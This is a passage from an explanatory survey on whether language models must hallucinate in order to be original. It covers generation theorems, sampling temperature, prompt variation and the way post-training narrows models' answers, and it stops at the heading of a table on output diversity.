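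The algorithm that achieves this uses Kleinberg and Wei's generator on most steps. Occasionally it speculates, picking one of the first few candidate sets at random and outputting that set's first unused string. If the ith deadline is at step i², there are 1,999 steps between the 999th deadline and the thousandth. With five candidates, the algorithm speculates on about 50 of these steps, or 2.5 percent, and takes about ten strings from each candidate. Between the 9,999th deadline and the ten-thousandth, 50 speculative steps would be only 0.25 percent of the total. The list of candidates slowly grows, so it eventually includes the hidden set, and from then on the speculative steps supply enough valid strings to meet the deadlines.

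Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination plays "a fundamental role in enabling exploration." Their proof supports devoting a small and shrinking share of effort to guesses that may fail. But they count every invalid output as a hallucination, including what a research assistant would call a failed conjecture, and their algorithm doesn't need to present its speculative strings as established. Whether errors are necessary also depends on how one measures coverage. If coverage only has to be high occasionally, a generator that eventually stops making errors can reach coverage of one half even under the tight deadline D(i) = i.

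### A lower bound for calibrated models

An older theorem, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gives a rate of hallucination for calibrated models, meaning those whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text they learned from. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance. Similarly, if a calibrated language model produces each statement in a group once in a million outputs, those statements appear on average once in a million documents.

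The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Under its assumptions, the following holds with at least 99 percent probability, for a model trained on n documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Suppose a model trains on a million documents that each state one true fact about someone's lunch, and half a million of these facts appear only once. The first term is 50 percent. If possible false lunches outnumber true ones by a billion to one, the third term is negligible, and the last is 0.7 percent. A perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 49.3 percent of its statements about lunches.

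Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much the data is missing. If half of the documents contain a fact found nowhere else, then about half of any new documents will probably contain facts the model has never seen. To match those frequencies, the model has to give a similar share of its output to unseen statements. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones.

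Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination isn't inevitable. In the lunch example, post-training that raised miscalibration to 30 percent would lower the bound to 19.3 percent. A model could get there by declining to talk about strangers' lunches, without losing any scientific ideas. Grading that rewards guessing is a separate cause of hallucination, and the bound doesn't depend on it. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to invent references, because most publications appear many times in the training data. The assistant's fake 2019 binding study would need another explanation, such as the model being too small to store every title.

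The exact numbers in the bound deserve less confidence than its direction. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study, tried to treat the bound as an equation and found that the coefficients varied considerably with model type, model size and the data.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, draw a conclusion that seems even worse for discovery. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework such a model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If at most a million of a trillion unseen statements are true, then on average at least 999,999 of every million unseen statements the model produces will be false. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still innovates and true statements remain rare among the unseen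 ones.

This result depends on the assumption that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for lunches but much less so for the blood-pressure drug, because its shape resembles that of a known blocker, which gives a chemist some reason to prefer it to a drug picked at random. The framework also defines a fact as anything that can appear in the source of the training data. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement found nowhere in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, much as every discovery does under the density definition that Rathkopf criticised.

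Das and Srivastava also trained n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They found that the share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges, one human panel and four language models, decided only whether a text could be a review. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether modern language models show the same pattern, and they expect that feedback could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

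### From sets of strings to scientific ideas

A theorem about breadth gives all valid strings equal weight. In the toy case, missing 6 is no worse than missing 10, but in science a treatment for liver scarring matters far more than another true sentence about aspirin. A generator could produce every useful idea despite missing infinitely many valid strings, while one that misses a single string could miss the treatment.

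Breadth, as Kalavasis and colleagues define it, is also a poor guide to what a laboratory would see. A string counts as covered if the generator has any chance of producing it, even one in a trillion trillion. Most language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, so they already have this kind of breadth but lack strict consistency. Developers usually want to know what happens if they cut a model's hallucination rate from, say, 10 percent to 5. The general question is how much of the valid set a generator must miss at a given error rate, and Kalavasis and colleagues list it as an open problem. They also suggest that models can combine imperfect consistency with imperfect breadth in practice, citing experiments in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small GPT models on artificial grammars.

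The impossibility proofs also describe worst cases. To show that a given generator fails, they need only one hidden set and one unhelpful sequence of examples. But scientists can choose their next experiment, and contrary evidence isn't timed to appear only after a model has settled on an answer.

Finally, the generators in these proofs have only one kind of output. They can offer 6 or withhold it, but they can't offer it as a guess. None of the theorems rules out a generator with two kinds of output. On the longer toy list, such a generator could report unseen multiples of 4 as established and offer the other even numbers as conjectures. The numbers it reported as established would be correct whichever set was hidden, and the two kinds of output together would cover every even number.

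## Temperature and other ways to vary what a model writes

Unlike the generators in those proofs, which choose their outputs by rule, a language model draws its words at random, so the most direct way to vary its output is to change how the software draws them. Temperature is the best-known setting for this. It affects both errors and variety, but it changes words much more than ideas, although people often treat it as a dial that runs from reliable to creative. Some companies have stopped letting developers adjust it. Changing the prompt usually varies the ideas more.

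### From scores to probabilities

Before each draw, a model gives every possible token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The drug blocks the", and their scores are 2, 1 and 0:

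| Temperature | "enzyme" (score 2) | "receptor" (score 1) | "channel" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100 percent. Software can't divide by zero, so at T = 0 it always takes the top token. At very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely, but their ranking by probability never changes. If one token is r times as likely as another at T = 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. For example, "enzyme" is 7.4 times as likely as "channel" at T = 1 and 2.7 times as likely at T = 2.

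Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Developers can use a cut-off to remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "enzyme" and "receptor" together reach 91 percent, so the software drops "channel" and the other two rise to 73 and 27 percent. Min-p instead keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. At a min-p of 0.1, "channel" stays because its 9 percent is more than a tenth of the 67 percent for "enzyme".

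The choice of cut-off matters most when the probability is spread over many tokens, as it is at high temperatures. Suppose two sensible tokens have 30 and 20 percent, and 50,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining half equally. To reach 90 percent, top-p has to include 40,000 of the nonsensical tokens. Min-p at 0.1 sets the threshold at 3 percent and removes them all. Both cut-offs give some strings a probability of exactly zero, so a model that uses either one loses some breadth in the strict sense that Kalavasis and colleagues use.

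A small risk at each word becomes a large one over a whole passage. If each word has a chance ε of derailing the text, for example by starting a meaningless phrase, then a passage of n words stays intact with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each word has a 0.1 percent chance of being odd, 82 percent of 200-word passages will contain no odd words. If the chance is 1 percent, only 13 percent of passages will. This calculation simplifies by assuming the same chance for every word, when one odd word can make the next more likely. But it shows why a temperature that seems harmless in a single sentence can ruin a page.

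### Why many attempts can reward a riskier setting

A laboratory that can test many proposals needs only one of them to work. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent in ten attempts and 92 percent in 50.

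A setting that does worse on average can solve more problems when it gets several attempts at each. For example, a cautious setting might solve half of all problems every time and the other half never, because it always repeats the same approach. Its success rate is 50 percent, however many attempts it gets. A more varied setting might have a 20 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its chance of solving a problem at least once overtakes the cautious setting's success rate at four attempts (59 percent) and reaches 89 percent at ten.

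The same holds when ideas differ in quality instead of either working or failing. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues point out in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) that a company developing a product cares about its best idea and can throw the others away. The quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much they vary. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best idea would then score about 7.3 if the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.5, but about 8.8 if the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

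These calculations assume that someone can recognise the best attempt. Programming tasks come close to meeting this assumption because automatic tests can check each attempt. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the HumanEval programming problems at a range of temperatures. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passed all hidden tests. Higher temperatures generally raised the share of problems solved.

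In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had small models write 20 tests per program and measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test ran. For Qwen3-1.7B, coverage rose from 5 percent at T = 0.2 to 60 percent at T = 1. Variety explains only part of this increase, since the tests at T = 1 also contained fewer syntax errors. For Gemma-1.1-2B, coverage rose from 1.4 to 5.4 percent even though the higher temperature produced more syntax errors.

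The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that they are independent, but attempts from a single prompt often fail for the same reason. Suppose that on some problem one prompt always fails, while another succeeds half the time. A developer who picks one of the two at random and uses it for all ten attempts will fail about 50 percent of the time. A developer who picks at random before each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success on each, so all ten fail 5.6 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that varying the prompt lowers the share of problems that remain unsolved after many attempts, as long as the varied prompts work about as well on their own as the original. They also find that the benefit can vanish if the system takes a majority vote among the answers instead of choosing one that passes the tests.

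In their experiment on MBPP, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 82.1 percent within 100 attempts using one fixed prompt. Adding varied instructions about how to approach the problem raised this to 89.9 percent. Assigning the model different roles, such as "mentor" or "innovator", made almost no difference, at 82.6 percent.

### What temperature does to ideas

Outside programming, the gains from temperature are much smaller. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, had the open model OLMo-7B finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects, at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. They measured originality as the share of short word sequences that don't occur in the model's training data, and had GPT-4o score quality. Their combined score, which they call novelty, is the harmonic mean of the two:

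novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

This mean is low if either part is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18. As the temperature went up, originality kept rising, but beyond some point quality fell faster, so the combined score rose and then fell. (Padmakumar and colleagues call this curve "U-shaped", but it is an upside-down U.) The best temperature differed between tasks.

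Unseen word sequences can come from new wording as well as from new ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked at the ideas themselves. They collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. GPT-4o then sorted every idea by the fitness goal it serves, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. A portable dumbbell set for travellers, for example, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. These three dimensions have 28 categories in total, which give 810 possible combinations.

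| Source of 990 ideas | Categories | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at T = 1 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o at T = 1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| People | 28 | 209 |

Raising the temperature by 50% narrowed the gap in combinations by less than a tenth. At a temperature of 2, the output was garbled so often that Deng and colleagues could not sort it reliably.

Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar pattern in ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, and defined diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.618 at T = 0 and 0.679 at T = 1, while students scored 0.773. Above T = 1 the output often became nonsensical. The modest gain up to T = 1 may partly reflect wording, because embeddings respond to phrasing. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a smart kettlebell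 and a smart jump rope have a high similarity score (0.71) because the model describes both in terms of sensors, tracking and an app. Two human suggestions to eat more fruit, phrased differently, have a similarity of only 0.37.

The formula helps explain why temperature affects wording more than concepts. At many positions in a sentence, several words would mean nearly the same thing, so even a small change in the probabilities alters the text. Only a few positions decide what the idea is about, and one option may have most of the probability there. Suppose that at such a position the usual idea has a probability of 98 percent and a rival idea has 2 percent. Another 1,000 tokens are nonsensical, each ten million times less likely than the usual idea, so together they have about 0.01 percent. At T = 1.5 the rival roughly triples to 7 percent, but the nonsensical tokens grow 200-fold to 2 percent,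 because raising the temperature shrinks large ratios more than small ones. In this example, most proposals would still start from the usual idea, and many more would become nonsensical partway through.

Repeated sampling also produces less variety than one might expect from random draws. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write each idea in a separate session, diversity was 0.452, compared with 0.679 when it wrote long lists. That difference is almost four times as large as the one from raising the temperature from 0 to 1. In a list, the model's earlier ideas are part of the text it continues from, so it can avoid repeating them. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 responses.

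One study seems to contradict this picture. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured diversity by meaning and found that it rises with temperature across models. At each step of a solution they sampled ten possible continuations and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

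H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. If all the continuations mean the same thing, H is 0. If they fall into five equally likely groups, H is 1.6. The measure agreed with human judgments of how broad a model's ideas were better than word-based measures did.

But H can rise without any new ideas. In the example above, shifting the same two ideas from 98 and 2 percent to 93 and 7 percent more than doubles it. A nonsensical continuation can also raise H by forming its own group. Tan and colleagues looked at the next step of a solution, whereas Deng and colleagues counted whole ideas across many sessions. So raising the temperature may well produce more alternative next steps while most sessions still end with the usual kinds of product.

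### Why zero temperature doesn't prevent hallucination

At T = 0 the software always takes the top token, so it repeats an error whenever the model rates the wrong word highest, as with the wrong protein name earlier. This setting helps where the model is usually right, because it removes the occasional wrong draw, and hurts where the model is usually wrong.

A model that has no information about a fact may spread its probability over many guesses. After the words "as a binding study by", it might give dozens of surnames a probability of 1 or 2 percent each. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely surname, even if its lead is slight, and the sentence looks just as confident as one about a real study.

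Zero temperature also hides a useful warning sign. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues originally proposed semantic entropy as a way to detect hallucinations. If a question has only one right answer and repeated samples give several different ones, the model is probably guessing. For an open question about how to treat liver scarring, several different answers may be just what a scientist wants. At T = 0 the samples are nearly identical, so this check can't work. (They may not be exactly identical, since rounding in the hardware and other requests on the same server can change the result slightly.)

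### Companies are withdrawing the setting

Many developers can no longer choose a temperature, at least for some of the strongest commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a cut-off that keeps a fixed number of tokens) to anything but the default. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return the same error. In August, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the main functions of its Python software kit.

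According to the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model accepts only a temperature of 1, and developers can't use top-k. It is less clear which settings Claude Fable 5.2 accepts, since Anthropic's announcement of 9 November 2026 doesn't mention them.

Other companies have made similar changes. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated and tells developers to remove them from their requests. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature setting, as Deng and colleagues found when they tried to repeat their experiment with it in August 2026. Anthropic and Google offer a control, called effort or thinking level, that sets how much a model reasons before it answers. This can't substitute for temperature, because more reasoning doesn't necessarily make answers more varied.

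Developers who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can still use any temperature or cut-off, because their own software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the tokens. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested Qwen and Llama models at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1. A developer who builds an AI scientist system on a closed model may have to vary its output in other ways.

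### Varying the prompt

Terwiesch and colleagues compared many ways of getting more varied ideas, each with a set of 100 product ideas:

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Mixture of four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
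| GPT-4o drafting ideas, then making them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with no additions, T = 1 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o with no additions, T = 0 | 0.618 |
| Existing ideas made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o writing one idea per session | 0.452 |

A persona is a short description of someone whose point of view the model should write from, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. A constraint might require the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. Personas increased diversity more than raising the temperature from T = 0 to T = 1 did, and constraints increased it nearly as much. Neither requires the software to draw less likely words.

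The random text has to be relevant to the task. Adding a sonnet made every prompt different but barely changed the ideas. Wang and colleagues found the same in programming, where 81.6 percent of problems were solved with a grammatical but irrelevant passage added to the prompt, slightly below the 82.1 percent with the plain prompt. They also tested five kinds of added text, from ideas for baking recipes to a word-for-word repetition of the question. Success was highest with suggestions that addressed the problem directly, and fell as the text became less relevant or closer to repeating the question.

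Terwiesch and colleagues found that when a model was asked to make ideas bolder repeatedly, many of them ended up with the same supposedly novel features, especially scents. An instruction to be original doesn't specify how, so the model may change ideas in the same way in every session.

Deng and colleagues explain why some prompts work better than others. People differ in what they know, so their first ideas already differ, whereas sessions of one model all draw on the same pool of knowledge and tend to start in the same place. Within a session, early ideas then influence later ones, as they do in people. A persona changes where a session starts. To loosen the hold of early ideas, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then expand them. They call this chain-of-thought prompting, a general name for having a model work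 in explicit steps. The table shows how many combinations of goal, need and product form each method produced in up to 990 ideas:

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Drafting and revising titles | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Personas of well-known fitness innovators | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Randomly chosen ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
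| Ordinary personas, with drafting and revising | 264 | 263 | 274 |

GPT-4o again did the sorting. People reached 208, and the combined method beat that by about a quarter or more with all three models. Without help, the newer models had a narrower range than GPT-4o, which Deng and colleagues tentatively link to post-training. But the newer models gained at least as much as GPT-4o from the better prompts.

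Ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who campaigned for library funding, worked better than the founders of famous fitness brands. Deng and colleagues suggest that texts often mention such founders together, so their names lead a model to similar ideas. But ordinary personas also kept each session closer to the persona's interests, and GPT-4o covered 0.88 new categories per additional idea, down from 1.02 without a persona. Drafting and revising raised the rate to 1.07.

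Drafting and revising did not make people's ideas more diverse, so the comparison with people is fair in that respect. But the model wrote all ten ideas at once when it drafted and revised, and one at a time otherwise. When Deng and colleagues had it draft and revise one idea at a time, the combined method still did best, but by a smaller margin.

For the research assistant working on liver scarring, the equivalent would be to start one session from the kidney literature, another from drugs that act on blood vessels, and a third from research on wound healing. It is uncertain whether this would help as much as it did for fitness products. Deng and colleagues counted kinds of ideas without judging how good they were, and they leave scientific discovery as an open question. A persona could also lead a model to make up facts that suit the role, but neither experiment tested this.

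In verbalized sampling, a method from Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, the user asks in a single prompt for several answers and the probability of each, and can then pick one at random or ask for answers that the model rates as unlikely. Writing several answers in one reply lets the model take the earlier ones into account, which probably explains some of the benefit. The large difference between lists and separate sessions in the experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues supports this explanation, although they did not ask for probabilities. The model writes the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match the probabilities from which the software draws. An answer with a stated probability of 2 percent isn't necessarily rare or a good idea.

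### Mixing models and steering their activations

Models from different companies tend to produce different ideas, so a pool of their ideas can be more varied than the output of one model. Terwiesch and colleagues tested a pool of 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its diversity score of 0.763 was statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773. The pool was only slightly more diverse than the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756, but it had a larger advantage over the four models' average of about 0.736. Mixing is therefore most useful when a developer doesn't know in advance which model will be the most varied on a new problem.

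Generating more ideas also helps, but slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance between each of 200 student ideas and the most similar GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with a pool of 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711, so some human ideas may have no close match even in a very large pool.

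Zhu and colleagues intervene inside the model. Their method, STARS, produces several texts in parallel and pushes them apart as the model writes:

1. At each token, the program reads the model's activations for every text. These are long lists of numbers from one layer of the network, which represent what the model has processed so far.
2. It treats each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Two texts that are developing along the same lines have arrows pointing in nearly the same direction.
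3. It adds a small push to each arrow. The pushes are at right angles to one another and all have the same length.
4. It chooses the pushes so that the arrows span as large a volume as possible. With two arrows, this is the area of the parallelogram between them, which is zero if they point the same way.
5. The model continues from the altered activations, and the cycle repeats at the next token.

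The length of the push matters, because too strong a push destroys the information in the activations and the text collapses.

In the test-writing task, STARS raised line coverage for Qwen3-1.7B at T = 1 from 60 to 91 percent. The share of tests with correct syntax also rose, from 18 to 72 percent, so the gain may come largely from having more working tests. Gemma's coverage rose from 5 to 35 percent even though its syntax got worse, which is better evidence that variety helped.

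Zhu and colleagues also tested STARS on scientific ideas by giving 118 scientific keywords to each of two models with about three billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini scored the ideas out of 10. The fluency score reflects how many different ideas a model produces. At T = 0.2, STARS raised the fluency of Qwen2.5-3B from 2.68 to 5.09. But ordinary sampling at T = 1 reached 5.42, so at low temperatures STARS mostly restored variety that the low temperature had removed. At T = 1, STARS raised the average over all scores only from 5.71 to 5.80, and originality from 6.22 to 6.30. STARS also needs access to a model's activations, so developers can use it only with models they run themselves.

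## Whether making a model more accurate makes it less original

Developers try to make a model's statements more accurate either by adding steps that check or correct each answer or by training the model further. In the experiments so far, the added steps mostly had small effects on originality, increasing it in some cases and reducing it in others. Further training can have a much larger effect, removing more than half of the variety in a model's answers. Only part of that loss comes from removing wrong answers, and the rest depends on which examples the model is trained to imitate and which answers are rewarded.

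### Three methods for reducing hallucination

In the most direct experiment, *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three existing methods for reducing hallucination to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how original the models' programs and stories were with and without each method. They expected all three to make the models less original.

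Chain of Verification has the model check its own work:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that could expose errors in the draft.
3. It answers those questions and recommends changes.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the recommendations into account.

If the draft says a 2019 binding study showed that the blood-pressure drug blocks the protein, one question might be who published the study. A model that can't answer may drop the citation.

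DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes the probabilities of the next token. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and software can read a prediction from any of them, not only the last. DoLa favours tokens that become more likely on the way up:

1. The software reads the predictions of the last layer and several earlier ones.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.
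3. It removes tokens that the last layer rates as unlikely, using a min-p cut-off of 0.1.
4. It scores each remaining token x by comparing the two layers, and turns the scores back into probabilities:

score(x) = log q_last(x) − log q_early(x)

Suppose the text so far is "Aspirin blocks the enzyme". The last layer gives "cyclooxygenase" and "kinase" 40 percent each, while the early layer gave them 10 and 40 percent. "Cyclooxygenase" has become four times as likely and "kinase" hasn't changed, so if no other token remains, their new probabilities are 80 and 20 percent.

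The third method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues added three passages from a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and solved problems. They left retrieval out of the story task because there was no obvious collection to search.

The programming task used 199 competition problems, with up to five programming techniques forbidden for each. Its measure of "divergent creativity" was

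techniques found in no human solution ÷ all techniques in the program

Each problem came with about 30 human solutions. If a program uses eight techniques and two of them appear in none of those solutions, it scores 25 percent. In the story task, a model revised a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. The story's score was the share of unique two-word sequences multiplied by the same shares for three- and four-word sequences.

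| Method | Change in programs | Change in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2 to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3 to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5 to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5 to −0.5%, with one result of about +3% | Down to −8% for Llama 1B, −3 to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | Between −5 and +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

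The changes are relative to each model's normal score. If 20 percent of a model's techniques were new, a 12.5 percent increase would bring that to 22.5 percent.

These results can't show what happens to originality when a model hallucinates less, because Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how often the models hallucinated. They measured the share of programs that passed every test and avoided the forbidden techniques, but it barely changed with any method, so there is little sign that the programs became more accurate. The divergent score also counts programs that don't work, so a strange technique in a broken program raises it. The story score measures repeated wording, not ideas, and an invented story contains few factual claims to get wrong.

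The reason for Chain of Verification's gains is also uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questions make a model consider more alternatives, but they did not test the steps separately. Drafting and revising without fact-checking also made GPT-4o's fitness ideas more varied, so revision alone might explain the gains.

To look more closely at DoLa, Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations in each part of the model to predict whether a program would be divergent. The early layers, which DoLa subtracts, gave the best predictions. They then strengthened the five layers most associated with divergent programs and weakened the five least associated. This raised the divergent scores of the Llama and Qwen-Coder models without lowering the share of correct programs. A classifier trained on Llama's output did not work for Qwen-Coder, so developers would have to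 repeat the procedure for each model.

Banerjee and colleagues call both tasks only proxies for scientific hypotheses. Still, the experiment shows that two methods for reducing hallucination can move a measure of originality in opposite directions, so trying to reduce hallucination does not necessarily reduce originality.

### Definitions that favour one answer

Other researchers have measured hallucination and creativity together, but their results depend heavily on how they define the two. *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) introduced a framework called HCL and reported a consistent trade-off. The researchers asked four Llama models, with up to 13 billion parameters, trivia questions that had at least three accepted answers. Each model answered every question 50 times. The hallucination score was the share of wrong answers, and the creativity score was the number of correct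 answers with different meanings. Both scores rose when the temperature went from 0.6 to 1, and larger models tended to score higher on both.

These definitions don't make a trade-off inevitable, since a model that alternated between three accepted answers would get a creativity score of 3 with no errors. But a wrong answer never counts as creative, and a right one counts only if it is already on the list, so HCL can't show that hallucination leads to new ideas. It measures how widely a model spreads its answers, and a higher temperature spreads them over both right and wrong ones. The creativity score may overstate the spread, because many accepted answers in TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, are different names for the same thing.

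HCL also compared layers within each model. In Llama 2-7B, answers read from layer 8 had a better combined score than those from the final layer, so the balance can vary even within one model.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, tried to separate useful hallucinations from harmful ones. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields. Six models each gave ten short answers per task. Other models rated the answers out of 5, and people checked the classifications. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contained factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles.

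An idea can meet those three thresholds for an intelligent hallucination without being false or unsupported. The untested link between the blood-pressure drug and the scarring protein would qualify if the judges rated it highly, even if it were clearly labeled as untested. HIC-Bench therefore gives no evidence that falsehoods are useful. Its "intelligent" category is better understood as the ideas that judges rated highly.

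The results are informative when read that way. This table shows the shares of intelligent and defective answers for three of the models:

| Model | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with retrieval | Relaxed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% and 1.3% | 7.9% and 0.1% | 18.6% and 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% and 1.2% | 49.0% and 0.2% | 71.1% and 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% and 8.7% | 4.7% and 5.8% | 6.3% and 4.5% |

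The strict prompt required factual accuracy, and the relaxed one encouraged innovation. In all six models, the relaxed prompt produced a larger number of highly rated ideas and fewer defective answers, which is the opposite of a trade-off. It also led to a slightly lower feasibility score. Retrieval reduced the number of both highly rated ideas and defective answers in every model, which fits a trade-off better. Lowering the temperature did the same in the five models that allowed it. But no one tested the ideas, and a limit of 70 tokens per answer left little room for factual mistakes.

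*CREATE* (2026) scores the chains of associations that models build between concepts. The score for creative usefulness fell steadily as the benchmark required a larger share of the links in each chain to be true. This drop would be expected with any filter, since a stricter one leaves fewer chains to count, so the ranking of the models is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with no filter and was still in the top two when every link had to be true.

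In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion from HCL. They gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models and scored each answer for imagination and hallucination. Of 189 correlations between types of imagination and types of hallucination, 23 passed their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For example, when asked to propose testable hypotheses from supplied evidence, models with better hypotheses made fewer citation errors (a correlation of −0.69).

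The definitions here favour a negative correlation between imagination and hallucination. One version of the imagination score counts novelty only if it also passes a check against the prompt. Another, which produced the figure of −0.69, also subtracts part of the hallucination score. Only six of the 22 negative correlations came from the version without these adjustments. Two people also rated the answers, and their ratings of imagination and hallucination had a correlation of only −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. The human ratings provide no evidence that more imaginative models hallucinate more, but they only weakly support Tang and colleagues' claim that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

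### How post-training narrows a model's answers

A newly trained model has only learned to continue text, and post-training usually turns it into an assistant in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then shows it pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. All three can reduce false statements, but they can also concentrate the model's probability on a few answers.

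A standard formula for training with rewards shows how this can happen. Developers often want high rewards without moving too far from the earlier model. If p(x) is the earlier probability of answer x and r(x) is its reward, the ideal new probability q(x) is proportional to

p(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where a smaller β lets the reward count for more. Suppose two ideas for treating liver scarring are equally sound and start out equally likely, but raters give the familiar one a reward of 1.0 and the unfamiliar one 0.8. With β = 0.1, the familiar idea rises to 88 percent. With β = 0.05, it reaches 98 percent. The model has not stopped making any false statement, but the unfamiliar idea has nearly disappeared.

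Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the original model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
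|---|---|---|---|---|
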